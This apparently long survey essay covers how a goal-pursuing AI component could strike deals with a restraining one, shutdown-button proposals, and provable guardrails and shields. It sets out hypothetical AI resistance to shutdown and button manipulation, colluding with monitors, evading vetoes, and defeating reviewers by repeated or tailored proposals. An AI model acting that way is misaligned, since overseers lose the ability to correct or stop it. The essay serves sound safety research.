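Now there is a third option, pepperoni with olives, which both members prefer to plain pepperoni. The committee can never swap plain pepperoni directly for pepperoni with olives. On 60% of evenings it starts with a plain pepperoni pizza and can swap it for a mushroom one. On the other 40% it starts with a mushroom pizza and can swap it for pepperoni with olives. The pepperoni member vetoes the first swap, and the mushroom member vetoes the second.

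| | Plain pepperoni | Mushroom | Pepperoni with olives | Pepperoni member's average | Mushroom member's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the pepperoni member | 2 | 0 | 3 | | |
| Value to the mushroom member | 0 | 3 | 1 | | |
| Evenings, with both vetoes in use | 60% | 40% | 0% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Evenings, if they accept every swap | 0% | 60% | 40% | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Evenings, under the randomized contract | 20% | 40% | 40% | 1.6 | 1.6 |

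Accepting every swap would make mushroom pizza more common, and the pepperoni member would gain nothing. So under the contract, the members always accept the swap from mushroom to pepperoni with olives, but they roll a die to accept the swap from plain pepperoni to mushroom only two times in three. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so they eat mushroom pizza as often as before. The only net change is that pepperoni with olives replaces plain pepperoni on 40% of evenings. Both members prefer that, so both would gain even if the numbers in the table were different.

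The members can keep adding contracts until there is no other arrangement they would both prefer. By a standard result in economics, the committee then acts as if it maximized a weighted sum of its members' utilities. That sum is itself a utility function, so the contracts have turned the committee into a single utility maximizer. In the example, the weights are 3 for the pepperoni member and 2 for the mushroom member. Plain pepperoni and mushroom then both score 6, and pepperoni with olives scores 11. The committee used to refuse to swap plain pepperoni for mushroom in either direction, but it is now indifferent between them and will swap whenever this helps it get the olives.

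### The same contract between a goal and a restraint

*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* applies the argument to an AI system with a shutdown button. People want the system to do useful work until someone presses the button, to stop when someone does, and neither to prevent nor to cause a press. This requires incomplete preferences. The system should spend resources to turn a poor working day into a good one, but none to exchange either kind of day for a shutdown or the reverse. If it were indifferent between a shutdown and each kind of day, it would also have to be indifferent between a poor day and a good one.

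Suppose a goal-pursuing part aims to get as much work done as possible, while a restraining part aims to have the system shut down on at least ten days in every hundred. People would press the shutdown button on ten days when something has gone wrong, and the system could get a lot done on those days. The two parts can agree to cause shutdowns on ten slow days instead and prevent them on the ten days when people want them. The number of shutdowns stays the same and the system gets more done. If the restraining part values the work even slightly, both parts gain.

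The people lose, because they wanted the button to work on those ten days. The restraining part accepts the deal only because its preferences cover how often the system shuts down, not whether anyone requested the shutdown. If its preferences covered requested shutdowns, every prevented one would count as a loss, and this deal would give it nothing in return. A reviewing model rewarded in training for a low number of incidents would have a similar gap, and could allow the deletion of one customer database in return for ten fewer formatting errors.

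A deal between the two parts therefore harms people only where the restraining part's preferences leave out their interests. Such gaps are hard to avoid, because the difficulty of specifying preferences completely is one of the reasons designers added a restraint.

Wentworth and Lorell have also proposed putting such a committee inside an AI system on purpose, to solve the shutdown problem. One subagent pursues the normal goal and the other pursues shutdown. Both must agree on each action; otherwise the system takes a default action. The first subagent plans as though the shutdown button will certainly stay unpressed, whatever the system does, and the second plans as though someone will certainly press it. Neither therefore has a reason to influence the button, and each will bet all its future influence on the outcome it expects. Whichever is right then takes control.

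The design needs a suitable default and two subagents that are permanently wrong about the button. If the default is to do nothing, and the shutdown subagent likes that best, that subagent will veto everything else. A version with many time steps has one subagent for each moment at which someone might press the button. Suppose an investment costs 1 now and returns 10 at every later step. The subagent that expects a shutdown right after the first step would veto the investment because it expects only the cost.

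*Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem* examines a simpler committee whose subagents know that their actions can affect the button. The committee uses the *Nash bargaining solution*, a standard formula for compromise, which picks the option with the highest product of the two subagents' utilities. If the shutdown subagent's utility is 0 whenever the system disobeys a press, the product is also 0, so the system shuts down when someone presses the button. But the product is a single utility function, and maximizing it gives the system a reason to interfere with the button before anyone presses it.

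Suppose the product is worth 0.8 if nobody presses the button and 0.3 if someone does, and the chance of a press is 50%. The expected value is 0.55. The system then finds an action that lowers both values by 0.05 but cuts the chance of a press to 10%. This raises the expected value to 0.70, so the system takes the action. If a press were worth more than no press, the system would have a reason to cause one. It would leave the button alone only if the two values were exactly equal, which would usually be a coincidence. The post shows that giving a shutdown goal an equal say in a bargain is not enough, but it does not present this as a refutation of Wentworth and Lorell's design, because their subagents hold different beliefs about the button.

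### Can preferences stay incomplete?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, whose own approach to the shutdown problem relies on incomplete preferences, objects that the argument for contracts depends on a *myopic veto rule*. A committee following this rule considers only the next step and takes it only if no member objects. It misses the olives because it has to pass through mushroom to get them, and those missed gains create the pressure to sign contracts. An agent with incomplete preferences could follow another rule, such as never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. The discussion under *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* takes up this objection.

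*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) addresses the objection with theorems. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss and it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain when it has a choice. Under the proposed rule, *Dynamic Strong Maximality*, the agent compares whole plans. At each point, it picks any plan it finds acceptable that was not strictly dominated earlier by another such plan. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule while reasoning backwards from the possible endings is invulnerable, even under uncertainty.

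Suppose a single agent with the committee's preferences starts with plain pepperoni, and can swap it for mushroom and then swap the mushroom for pepperoni with olives. Its plans can end with any of the three pizzas. The rule excludes plain pepperoni, because pepperoni with olives is better, but allows the other two. The agent may choose either of those without preferring it to the other. So the agent avoids the waste and still has a gap in its preferences.

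Petersen also examined whether such an agent would gradually come to act as though its preferences were complete, an effect called *trammelling*. The hardest cases are ones where the agent did not foresee the choices it would face. If no new options appear later, no trammelling occurs. If new options appear, the number of mutually incomparable options permanently limits how much trammelling can occur. So however many choices the agent makes, there are still some sets of options within which it never has to favour one over another.

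Wentworth replied that this may prove the wrong thing, because the agent settles on a plan at the start and then behaves as though it preferred that plan, and behaviour is what matters for a shutdown button. In the pizza example, the agent goes through mushroom to get to olives. Similarly, a system with a shutdown button might plan to arrange its own shutdown in order to restart in better conditions. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off toward the hay, its destination is predictable, but it still does not prefer hay. Petersen agrees that having several acceptable plans is not enough to keep an agent from resisting shutdown, and relies on the other conditions in Thornley's proposal to prevent this.

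The theorems answer the charge that incomplete preferences defeat themselves. They leave open whether an agent that has them will avoid manipulating the button.

Thornley's 2025 version of the proposal addresses the button directly. In it, a *trajectory* is a possible life of the agent, and its length is how long the agent runs before shutdown. The agent should satisfy Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), which means it has preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. "No preference" is defined by behaviour, as choosing at random between the two.

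Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply that an agent will maximize expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. Such an agent acts roughly like a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect when they die.

An earlier statement of the proposal illustrates this with an agent that makes money for its user and can either leave the shutdown button alone or block it.

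| | Leave the button alone | Block the button |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an early shutdown | 90% | 10% |
| Earnings if shutdown comes early | 1 | 0 |
| Earnings if shutdown comes late | 3 | 2 |
| Expected earnings | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximizer blocks the button because its expected earnings are 1.8 if it does and 1.2 if it doesn't. An agent that ignores the probabilities of early and late shutdown compares the earnings in each case separately. Leaving the button alone earns more in both cases, so the agent leaves it alone. Thornley argues that trammelling would not undo this, because it can fill gaps in an agent's preferences but cannot reverse existing ones.

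Thornley suggests training such an agent by lowering its reward when it repeatedly chooses trajectories of the same length, while preventing it from observing or remembering its earlier choices. The agent then does best by varying its choices at random. Thornley and colleagues found that the method worked well in simple reinforcement learning agents.

The example works only if blocking the button uses resources. Thornley argues that resisting shutdown nearly always takes time, energy or computing power. If it took none, both columns would show the same earnings for each length, and the agent would have no reason under this argument to leave the button alone. The proposal also concerns when an agent shuts down, whereas a restraining part usually approves or refuses individual actions. An agent could be neutral about its own shutdown and still want a refused payment to go through.

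These replies are also less useful for a system with two separate components, because they describe a single agent with incomplete preferences and no second party inside it to bargain with. Petersen distinguishes such an agent from a group of subagents, and regards collusion as the major initial hurdle to creating incomplete preferences by combining subagents.

### What a deal needs

Designers of a divided system can still make deals difficult. The randomized pizza contract, for example, works only if both members keep to it. If the pepperoni member goes back to vetoing the first swap while the mushroom member still allows the second, the pepperoni member's average rises from 1.6 to 2.4 and the mushroom member's falls to 0.4. If only the mushroom member cheats, the numbers are reversed. If both cheat, both return to 1.2. This is a prisoner's dilemma: each member does better by cheating whatever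 the other does, so the contract fails unless something enforces it.

Two parts that deal with each other repeatedly can keep a bargain without formal enforcement, because each can punish the other later for breaking it. A restraining part that keeps no memory between reviews cannot do this. Memory may matter less if the two parts are near copies of one model, because each might predict that the other will reason as it does and cooperate on that basis. That prediction is harder if the parts have separate weights and training.

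The parts also have to agree on which actions to exchange and how often, which usually takes communication. Xiang's design removes the obvious channel by giving the planning model only status codes. But the restraining part can still convey information by deliberately choosing a series of approvals and refusals to signal it.

Both parts must also expect to gain, which depends on their beliefs. Suppose the pepperoni member thought that the committee started with mushroom on only 10% of evenings. It would expect to lose 2 on 60% of evenings (two-thirds of the other 90%), an average loss of 1.2, and to gain 3 on 10%, an average gain of 0.3, so it would refuse the contract. Shared beliefs about how often each case arises therefore make this deal possible. Disagreement can also create a deal, as in Wentworth and Lorell's design, where each subagent is sure it will win the bet.

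Finally, the restraining part must have a stake in the bargain, meaning that its objective must depend on something the goal-pursuing part can provide. A predictor with no stake in outcomes would have no reason to trade its verdict. It could still be wrong, or be lenient toward another model, without any bargain between them.

### Paying the restraining part to be honest

When the restraining part does have a stake, the designer can try to offer it more than the goal-pursuing part does. Economists have studied this problem in firms and regulated industries. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) treats an organization as a three-level hierarchy in which a *principal* owns the business, an *agent* does the work, and a *supervisor* collects information about the agent for the principal.

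The agent's output depends on both effort and how favourable conditions are, and the principal can observe neither. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of the conditions and can hide it by claiming to have found nothing, but cannot forge it. If conditions were good, the agent has a reason to pay the supervisor to hide the proof, because the principal would otherwise expect more output for the same pay. Tirole concludes that such coalitions can considerably reduce both supervisory effort and communication within the hierarchy.

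To prevent the deal, the principal must reward the supervisor for an honest report at least as much as the supervisor could get from the agent for silence. Suppose a harmful act is worth 10 to the agent, and side payments keep only 60% of their value because the agent has to make them secretly or in an inconvenient form. The supervisor can then receive at most 6 from the agent, so the reward for an honest report must be at least 6.

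The principal can lower the reward needed to prevent a deal by making the act less valuable to the agent or the side payment less efficient. If no single act could bring the agent more than 3, a reward of 1.8 would be enough. If side payments kept only 10% of their value, a reward of 1 would prevent the original deal. In an AI system, the side payment could be a higher score on a shared task, and scoring the two parts separately would block it.

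A fixed reward has the same weakness as the fixed penalty on harm. If a more capable agent finds an act worth 1,000, the reward has to rise from 6 to 600.

The reward also depends on proof that the supervisor cannot forge. If it could invent evidence, a reward of 6 per report would encourage it to falsely accuse the agent of harmful acts, which is overreach. A reviewing model's statement that an action "looks dangerous" is easy to produce and hard to check. Designers who reward reports therefore need to require evidence that someone else can verify, such as the command that would have deleted a database.

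Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extend Tirole's model to deals that the parties make before any evidence exists, in which the agent pays the supervisor not to investigate. This can be more attractive than a deal to hide evidence, because the supervisor also saves the cost of investigating.

Suppose an investigation costs the supervisor 1 and finds proof 80% of the time. Avoiding it is worth an average of 8 to the agent, but a payment of that size is worth only 4.8 to the supervisor. With a reward of 6 for proof, investigating brings the supervisor an average of 3.8 after costs, so it accepts the payment. The reward would have to rise to 7.25 to prevent this. If the investigation found proof only 10% of the time, the reward would have to be 16. But if it cost just 0.1 and found proof 80% of the time, 6.125 would be enough. This fits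 Bac and Kucuksenel's result that the principal can ignore deals of this kind when supervision is cheap and likely to produce information.

For AI systems, this is an argument for making checks easy to run and effective before considering the size of the reward. It also means that auditing a restraining part's reports is not enough, because a reviewing model that has stopped reading long files closely may still submit only honest reports.

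### Splitting the supervisor in two

Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, study a government that divides supervision among several regulators, none of whom can be trusted to serve the public. They find that separation can protect against capture because each regulator has only part of the information and less discretion to misuse it. Competition between the regulators then makes collusion cheaper to prevent.

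Suppose two supervisors each hold one piece of evidence about the agent. Hiding one piece is worth 10 to the agent if the other supervisor has found nothing, but only 4 if the other has already reported, because the principal is then watching the agent anyway. Neither supervisor knows which case applies, so one that wants to be sure of a deal can ask the agent for at most 4, which is worth 2.4 to the supervisor after losses. A reward of 2.4 is enough to keep that supervisor honest, so the two rewards total 4.8, compared with 6 for a single supervisor who knows everything.

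This works only if the supervisors ask for amounts the agent is sure to accept. A supervisor could instead ask for 10 and file an honest report if the agent refused. With a reward of 2.4, it would receive 6 if the agent accepted and 2.4 if not, so it would lose nothing by trying. The reward would have to go back up to 6 to prevent this, and splitting the job would then save nothing. Laffont and Martimort therefore limit their result to "safe side-contracting offers", which the agent accepts whatever its private characteristics.

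Splitting supervision helps even if the second supervisor is no stricter than the first and makes the same mistakes, because each supervisor is uncertain how much its silence is worth. Designers would lose that benefit if the two reviewing models shared their findings before reporting, or if the agent could tell each what the other had found.

### Why the goal-pursuing part would pay

In these examples, the harmful act is worth a given amount to the agent. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that removing a veto is useful for almost any goal, including a benign one. Clark writes about human power to override a capable AI system, but the same reasoning applies to a veto held by a component.

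Suppose that a project is worth 100 to the agent if nobody intervenes and 20 if someone does, and that the chance of intervention is 5%. The expected value is 96, so the possibility of a veto reduces it by 4. The agent has an incentive to remove that possibility if it can do so by giving up less than 4 in value, even if it doesn't dislike the people who hold the veto or fear shutdown for its own sake. If every way of removing it means giving up more than that, Clark says that the agent has only "a regret". Making a veto harder to evade is therefore a defence even if the agent's goal stays the same.

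Clark argues that an agent with the goal of improving human welfare could still make people less likely to override it, even though the goal rules out destroying humanity. The people who can use the veto are usually a tiny fraction of those whose welfare counts. If there are 1,000 overseers in a world of eight billion people, and the goal weighs everyone's welfare equally, the overseers account for one part in eight million of the total. Even a severe loss to all of them would barely change that total, so a small gain to other people could outweigh it. This is another case of a deal that harms people whom the preferences leave out or nearly leave out.

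Clark openly states that the argument about overseers assumes that welfare adds up across people, that the harm stays with the overseers, and that the agent sees no value in having its mistakes corrected. To compare the gains with the losses, Clark also assumes, without evidence, that a key ratio equals one, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. An incentive also doesn't establish how a system will behave, and Clark leaves open whether today's trained systems internally represent shutdown as something bad.

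Clark's argument also assumes complete preferences. Clark notes that it does not cover the kind of agent Thornley wants to build, because Thornley's proposal rejects this premise rather than the conclusion. How widely the argument applies therefore depends partly on whether incomplete preferences can last, which is disputed.

The most important condition is that the agent regards both its goal and its ability to pursue that goal as settled. An agent that is uncertain about either may want to keep the veto. Suppose that the agent has made a mistake in the 5% of cases where someone intervenes, and that in those cases the project would be worth −50 if nobody stopped it. Intervention still leaves it worth 20. The expected value is 92.5 without the veto and 96 with it, so the veto is now worth 3.5 to the agent. A goal-pursuing part that understood this would accept some loss to keep the restraining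 part in place.

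## What has been proved about blocking risky actions

Even a restraining part that makes no deals has to judge which actions are dangerous. Researchers have proved that it can do this reliably under certain conditions, mostly about what information it has. The oldest of these results makes the strongest assumption, that the restraining part has a correct model of the agent's environment.

### Shields built from a model

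A reinforcement learning agent learns by trying actions and collecting rewards, so it will also try dangerous actions unless something stops it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed a *shield*, a program that blocks any action that could lead the agent to break a formally stated rule.

The running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy. Between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Opening it at 94 litres would not make the tank overflow immediately, but six more litres could flow in before the valve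 could close again.

To find such limits, a program treats the problem as a game between the agent and the environment. It identifies every state from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. The shield then allows an action only if every possible result is one of those states. For the water tank, the game has 602 states.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the system never breaks the rule as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, because it blocks an action only when the action has a real chance of causing a violation in some environment that fits the model and the observations so far. So the miss rate is zero if the model is correct, and the only false blocks are those that the model's uncertainty makes unavoidable.

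A shield also avoids the bad fallbacks that weaken an ordinary veto, because it allows an action only if a safe one will still be available afterward. For example, it would stop an agent from taking a database offline if no safe step could follow.

In one version, the shield replaces unsafe actions with safe ones, and the agent may never learn to avoid the unsafe ones. The shield therefore has to stay on after training.

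The guarantee fails if the model is wrong. If the inlet could really deliver 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the tank to 102. Much of the later work tries to rely on less knowledge of the system. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that unconditional guarantees are often too conservative, and uses a shield that permits a set level of risk. It estimates the probabilities of different outcomes while the agent learns, and updates the shield accordingly. This still requires knowing all the possible states and which of them can follow which. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns a statistical model of unknown dynamics and switches to a prepared backup policy when necessary. *ProSh* (2025) needs no model, but its guarantee depends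 on the accuracy of a learned estimate of risk.

A shield that learns risks from data can underestimate them when it has little data. If an action has been tried ten times without an accident, a shield that relies on the observed frequency estimates the risk as zero. The formula used in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) puts the upper limit on the true risk at 31%, with 95% confidence. After 1,000 tries without an accident, the limit falls to 0.4%. The paper's shield plans for the worst probabilities that fit the data.

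It also carries a *violation budget* from one step to the next. If the total permitted risk is 4%, the agent may accept an 8% risk if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, because the average is still 4%.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield in three simulated environments, including a version of Pacman. It met the required safety level throughout. With few samples, however, it gave up a lot of reward, and in one environment they could not build a shield until they had more data. Shields that relied on observed frequencies often earned more reward but frequently missed the safety threshold with small or moderate samples.

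### A bound that covers many theories

Most of these shields need a manageable model of the environment's possible states. Nobody can write one for an agent that sends emails and edits software. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single model with many *theories*. Each theory assigns probabilities to observations and to the harm each action would cause in each context.

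Each theory *s* starts with a *prior* weight P(*s*), which represents how plausible it is before any data. After the data *D* arrive, its *posterior* weight is proportional to the prior weight times the probability that the theory gave to those data:

P(*s* | *D*) ∝ P(*s*) · P(*D* | *s*)

If one theory gave the data twice the probability that a rival did, its weight relative to that rival doubles. One of the theories, *t*, is true, but nobody knows which.

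Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. If the members vote, the majority can overrule the one who correctly predicts harm. Following the most pessimistic member would be safe, but one member with unfounded fears could then block every action. They propose following the most pessimistic member who is still plausible. Their two main propositions define "plausible" differently.

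Suppose an agent proposes an action and three theories remain:

| Theory | Posterior weight | Chance of harm | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 70% | 1% | 0.7% |
| Moderate | 25% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Pessimistic | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |

The weighted average chance of harm is 7.7%. Proposition 3.3 instead picks the theory with the highest product of weight and chance of harm, which here is the pessimistic one. Call the theory picked in this way *c*, for cautious. If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, then after enough of them

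P(harm | *x*, *t*, *D*) ≤ P(harm | *x*, *c*, *D*)

where *x* is the action and its context. In words, the true chance of harm is no higher than the cautious theory's estimate.

With enough data, the true theory has the largest weight. The cautious theory's weight times its predicted chance of harm is at least as high as the true theory's. Since the cautious theory has no more weight, its predicted chance of harm must be at least as high. But the proposition gives no bound on how much data is enough.

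An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so its observations are not independent draws. Proposition 4.5 covers this case. It ranks the theories by weight and keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The estimate is then the highest chance of harm among the theories it keeps. In the example, the moderate theory has 25/95 of the combined weight, or about 26%, and the pessimistic one has 5%. If the system refuses any action whose estimated chance of harm is above 5%, α determines the verdict:

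| α | Theories kept | Estimated chance of harm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | optimistic | 1% | allowed |
| 0.10 | optimistic, moderate | 10% | refused |
| 0.01 | all three | 90% | refused |

Setting α to 0.30 allows an action that has a 90% chance of causing harm if the pessimistic theory is true, but setting it to 0.01 blocks an action that is almost harmless if the optimistic theory is true.

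The proposition states how small α has to be. Let δ be the tolerated probability that the guarantee fails, and *S*(α) the set of theories kept. If α < δ · P(*t*), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(harm | *x*, *t*, *D*) ≤ the maximum of P(harm | *x*, *s*, *D*) over all *s* in *S*(α)

for every action and at every time. This works because the weight of the true theory rarely collapses. With probability at least 1 − δ, it never falls below δ times its prior weight, so the true theory stays in the set, and the maximum over the set can't be lower than the true theory's own estimate.

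Both propositions assume that the true theory has a positive prior weight. If its prior weight is zero, no amount of data can raise it. The posterior then tends to favour the remaining theories that best predict the observations, but a theory can predict ordinary observations well and still be wrong about a rare disaster.

Including more theories makes it more likely that the true one is among them, but makes the guarantee harder to use. With a million equally weighted theories and a tolerated failure probability of 5%, α would have to be below 0.00000005. With α that small, the system would also keep very implausible theories, and any one of them could block an action.

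The theories can also differ on what "harm" means. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when someone records it. While the records are accurate, both fit the data equally well. An agent could exploit this by tampering with the records. If α is small enough, the system probably keeps both theories, so it can refuse the first attempt at tampering, provided that the theory about actual harm counts tampering as harmful.

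### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated gambling machine (a "bandit") with ten arms. Each arm has some of ten features, which the agent can see. Some features add 1 to the reward for pulling an arm and the rest add nothing, and each reward also includes random noise. The agent has to learn which features are rewarded. It starts with 1,024 (2¹⁰) theories, one for each possible set of rewarded features, and gives them all equal weight.

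If the reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. Bengio and colleagues chose this design to imitate cases in which profit conflicts with safety. Each episode lasted at most 25 steps, and they averaged the results over 10,000 episodes.

Raising α made the guardrail based on Proposition 4.5 overreach less but miss more dangerous actions. With α close to 0, it refused almost every action, so there were few deaths and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely refused anything and deaths were frequent. Taking more risk increased the reward up to a point, but with the limit on estimated harm at 10%, early deaths eventually began to reduce it.

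In the middle of the range, the guardrail performed about as well as one that used the weighted average of all the theories. The guardrail based on Proposition 3.3 was about as cautious as one with a very small α, although the experiment did not meet that proposition's assumptions.

The guarantee also covers only a small part of the range of α. Since each theory starts with a weight of 1/1,024, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005, and above about 0.001 the proposition guarantees nothing. In practice, the estimate was at least as high as the true chance of harm much more often than the proposition requires, but for large α this was mostly because it overestimated the risk of the less dangerous actions. When an action had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated that chance.

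This toy problem was small enough for a computer to go through every theory. Bengio and colleagues list six problems that stand between the propositions and a working safeguard:

- limiting how much the guardrail overestimates harm, perhaps with the help of a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour;
- estimating posterior weights efficiently;
- finding the cautious theory quickly enough to use it before each action;
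- working with partial explanations, since a complete theory of the world is too large to compute with;
- turning a description of harm in ordinary language into something that has a probability;
- correcting for the errors of a learned estimator.

The last of these matters most for a divided system. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the agent might learn to exploit the estimator's mistakes. The propositions hold for every action, including those an adversary picks, but only if the system computes the estimates exactly. A neural network would only approximate them, and a wide search tends to find the actions whose risk it underestimates, as with the three plans.

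### A predictor without a goal

A learned risk estimator could also acquire goals during training and distort its estimates to serve them. This would give it a stake in the outcome, which collusion requires. The nonprofit LawZero, whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, is developing Scientist AI to avoid this problem. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that the right kind of training makes a dangerous predictor very unlikely.

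An ordinary language model learns to continue human text, so it may also learn to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. Scientist AI's training data would instead present most text as a record that a particular source made a statement on a particular date, and the predictor would have to estimate whether the statement is true. Only direct measurements, proofs and the outputs of computations would enter the data as facts.

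The design also requires *consequence-invariant* training, in which developers never reward or select a predictor for what its answers cause. They can't even choose between saved versions based on how well each predicted events after release, because a predictor could improve that score by steering events toward its predictions. The predictor still learns to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers.

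A guardrail outside the predictor uses these forecasts to compare the chance of harm if the system releases an answer with the chance if it withholds the answer. It blocks the release if releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold. The log-odds of a probability *p* are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). A rise in probability from 0.1% to 1% raises the log-odds by 2.3, while a rise from 10% to 20% raises them by only 0.8. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail would block the first and allow the second, even though the second adds far more risk in absolute terms.

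The comparison assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that situations where silence is risky, as with GRACE's therapy assistant, need a separate analysis.

The main theorem is about the outcome of training. It counts a predictor as dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, it raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit. The theorem states that

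probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* · *R*

Randomly initialized predictors can be sorted into groups with similar scores on the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If no group had more than one dangerous predictor in a billion and training raised the share at most a thousandfold, the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. This bound takes only a few lines of algebra, but the safety argument depends on whether *R* and *C* are small.

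The case for a small *R* is that serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. For example, for a mental-health chatbot to gradually harm 100 users, each over 100 risky turns, the guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 turns. If 1% of predictors made each mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues present this number only as an illustration. It is so small because the calculation assumes independence, which the theorem does not. A predictor with a blind spot for slow manipulation might misjudge all of those turns for the same reason, and the share of dangerous predictors would then be close to the share with that blind spot.

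*C* is plausibly small because consequence-invariant training never directly rewards a predictor for being dangerous, so any push in that direction would be accidental. But Bengio and colleagues say that neither *R* nor *C* can be computed directly in practice. Tests could refute the claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find them would not prove the claim. Testing is also hard at the high scores that matter most, because randomly initialized predictors almost never score as well as trained ones.

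The theorem has other limits. It measures risk by the ideal posterior, and this measure may miss hazards that the data do not reveal. The theorem also does not cover deliberate misuse, uncoordinated honest mistakes, attacks through malicious queries, or interactions between several predictors. Someone still has to specify the harm. The 2026 paper sets requirements for the step that labels the training data but does not provide a finished algorithm for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the argument "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee".

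Even if the argument succeeds, someone could still build the predictor into an agent, as Bengio and colleagues state in their abstract. A short program could use the predictor to forecast the results of each of a thousand possible actions and then carry out the most profitable one, so the whole system would have a goal even though the predictor had none.

LawZero plans to use Scientist AI as a guardrail for other companies' models and is also researching agents built on it. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the predictor as one component among several. When an agent proposes to deploy a software patch, for example, a separate layer compares the predicted risks with fixed thresholds, and the wider system adds independent verification and operational controls.

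### Repeated proposals

A restraining part with a low miss rate can still fail if the agent keeps trying. If the restraining part misses 5% of harmful proposals and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* harmful proposals gets through is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Attempts | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 60 | 95% |

To keep the chance that a risky action gets through at least once in 20 attempts below 5%, the miss rate would have to be below about 0.26% per attempt. At a 5% miss rate, limiting the agent to three attempts instead of 20 lowers that chance from 64% to 14% without any improvement in the restraining part. For this limit to work, the system has to recognize a reworded or slightly altered version of an action as another attempt at the same action.

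Real attempts are rarely independent. An agent gains nothing by resubmitting an identical action to a reviewer that always gives the same verdict on the same input, but an agent that learns from each refusal may succeed sooner than the table shows.

With probability 1 − δ, the bound in Proposition 4.5 holds for all actions at all times. So, at least when the system can compute the bound exactly, an agent can't make it more likely to fail by proposing more actions. However, the risks of correctly allowed actions still add up. In the bandit experiment, even a guardrail that used the true theory had many deaths when it allowed actions with up to a 10% chance of an explosion. At exactly 10% per step, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%.

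Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' violation budget prevents this by limiting the risk of the whole sequence, whereas Scientist AI's guardrail judges one release at a time. The 2026 paper acknowledges that many acceptable releases could add up to a larger effect, but it assumes that the total stays within the limit. It suggests dividing a fixed risk budget among the releases, but anyone building a concrete system would first have to establish how their risks combine.

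### Reviewers that each see part of a plan

A sequence of actions can be harmful even when no single step is risky. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) gives the example of an agent that retrieves a sensitive document, summarizes it and sends the summary to someone outside the company. The company's rules may permit each step but forbid the sequence.

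Companies typically have separate controls for network connections, user identities, devices and data. These check, respectively, whether an AI agent may contact the mail server, is using a valid account, is running on a secure machine and may read a document. Even if all four controls correctly approve, the agent can still email the document's contents outside the company.

In veto player theory, four vetoes are at least as restrictive as one. That is still true here, but the extra vetoes don't prevent the harm, because it depends on a fact that none of the four controls checks. Adding a fifth control that doesn't check this fact wouldn't help either.

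Tallam proposes a single reviewer, called the reasoning plane, that sees the agent's whole plan, the people and agents it is acting for, and what it has already done in the session. The reviewer makes one decision, which the four existing controls then enforce. If the agent has read a confidential document, the reviewer can forbid external messages for the rest of the session. It can also look for a series of changes that were each authorized but together turn a business process into one that nobody approved.

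This remedy requires the reviewer to see a plan, but Tallam notes that most current agent software provides little opportunity to check one before the agent starts to act. The design also concentrates judgement in one component. A mistake there passes through all the other controls, and the threat analysis assumes that nobody has compromised that component. Tallam argues for the design's safety properties from its structure but does not formally prove them. The reference implementation covers only the core of the policy engine, and Tallam has not yet tested the full system with live agents.

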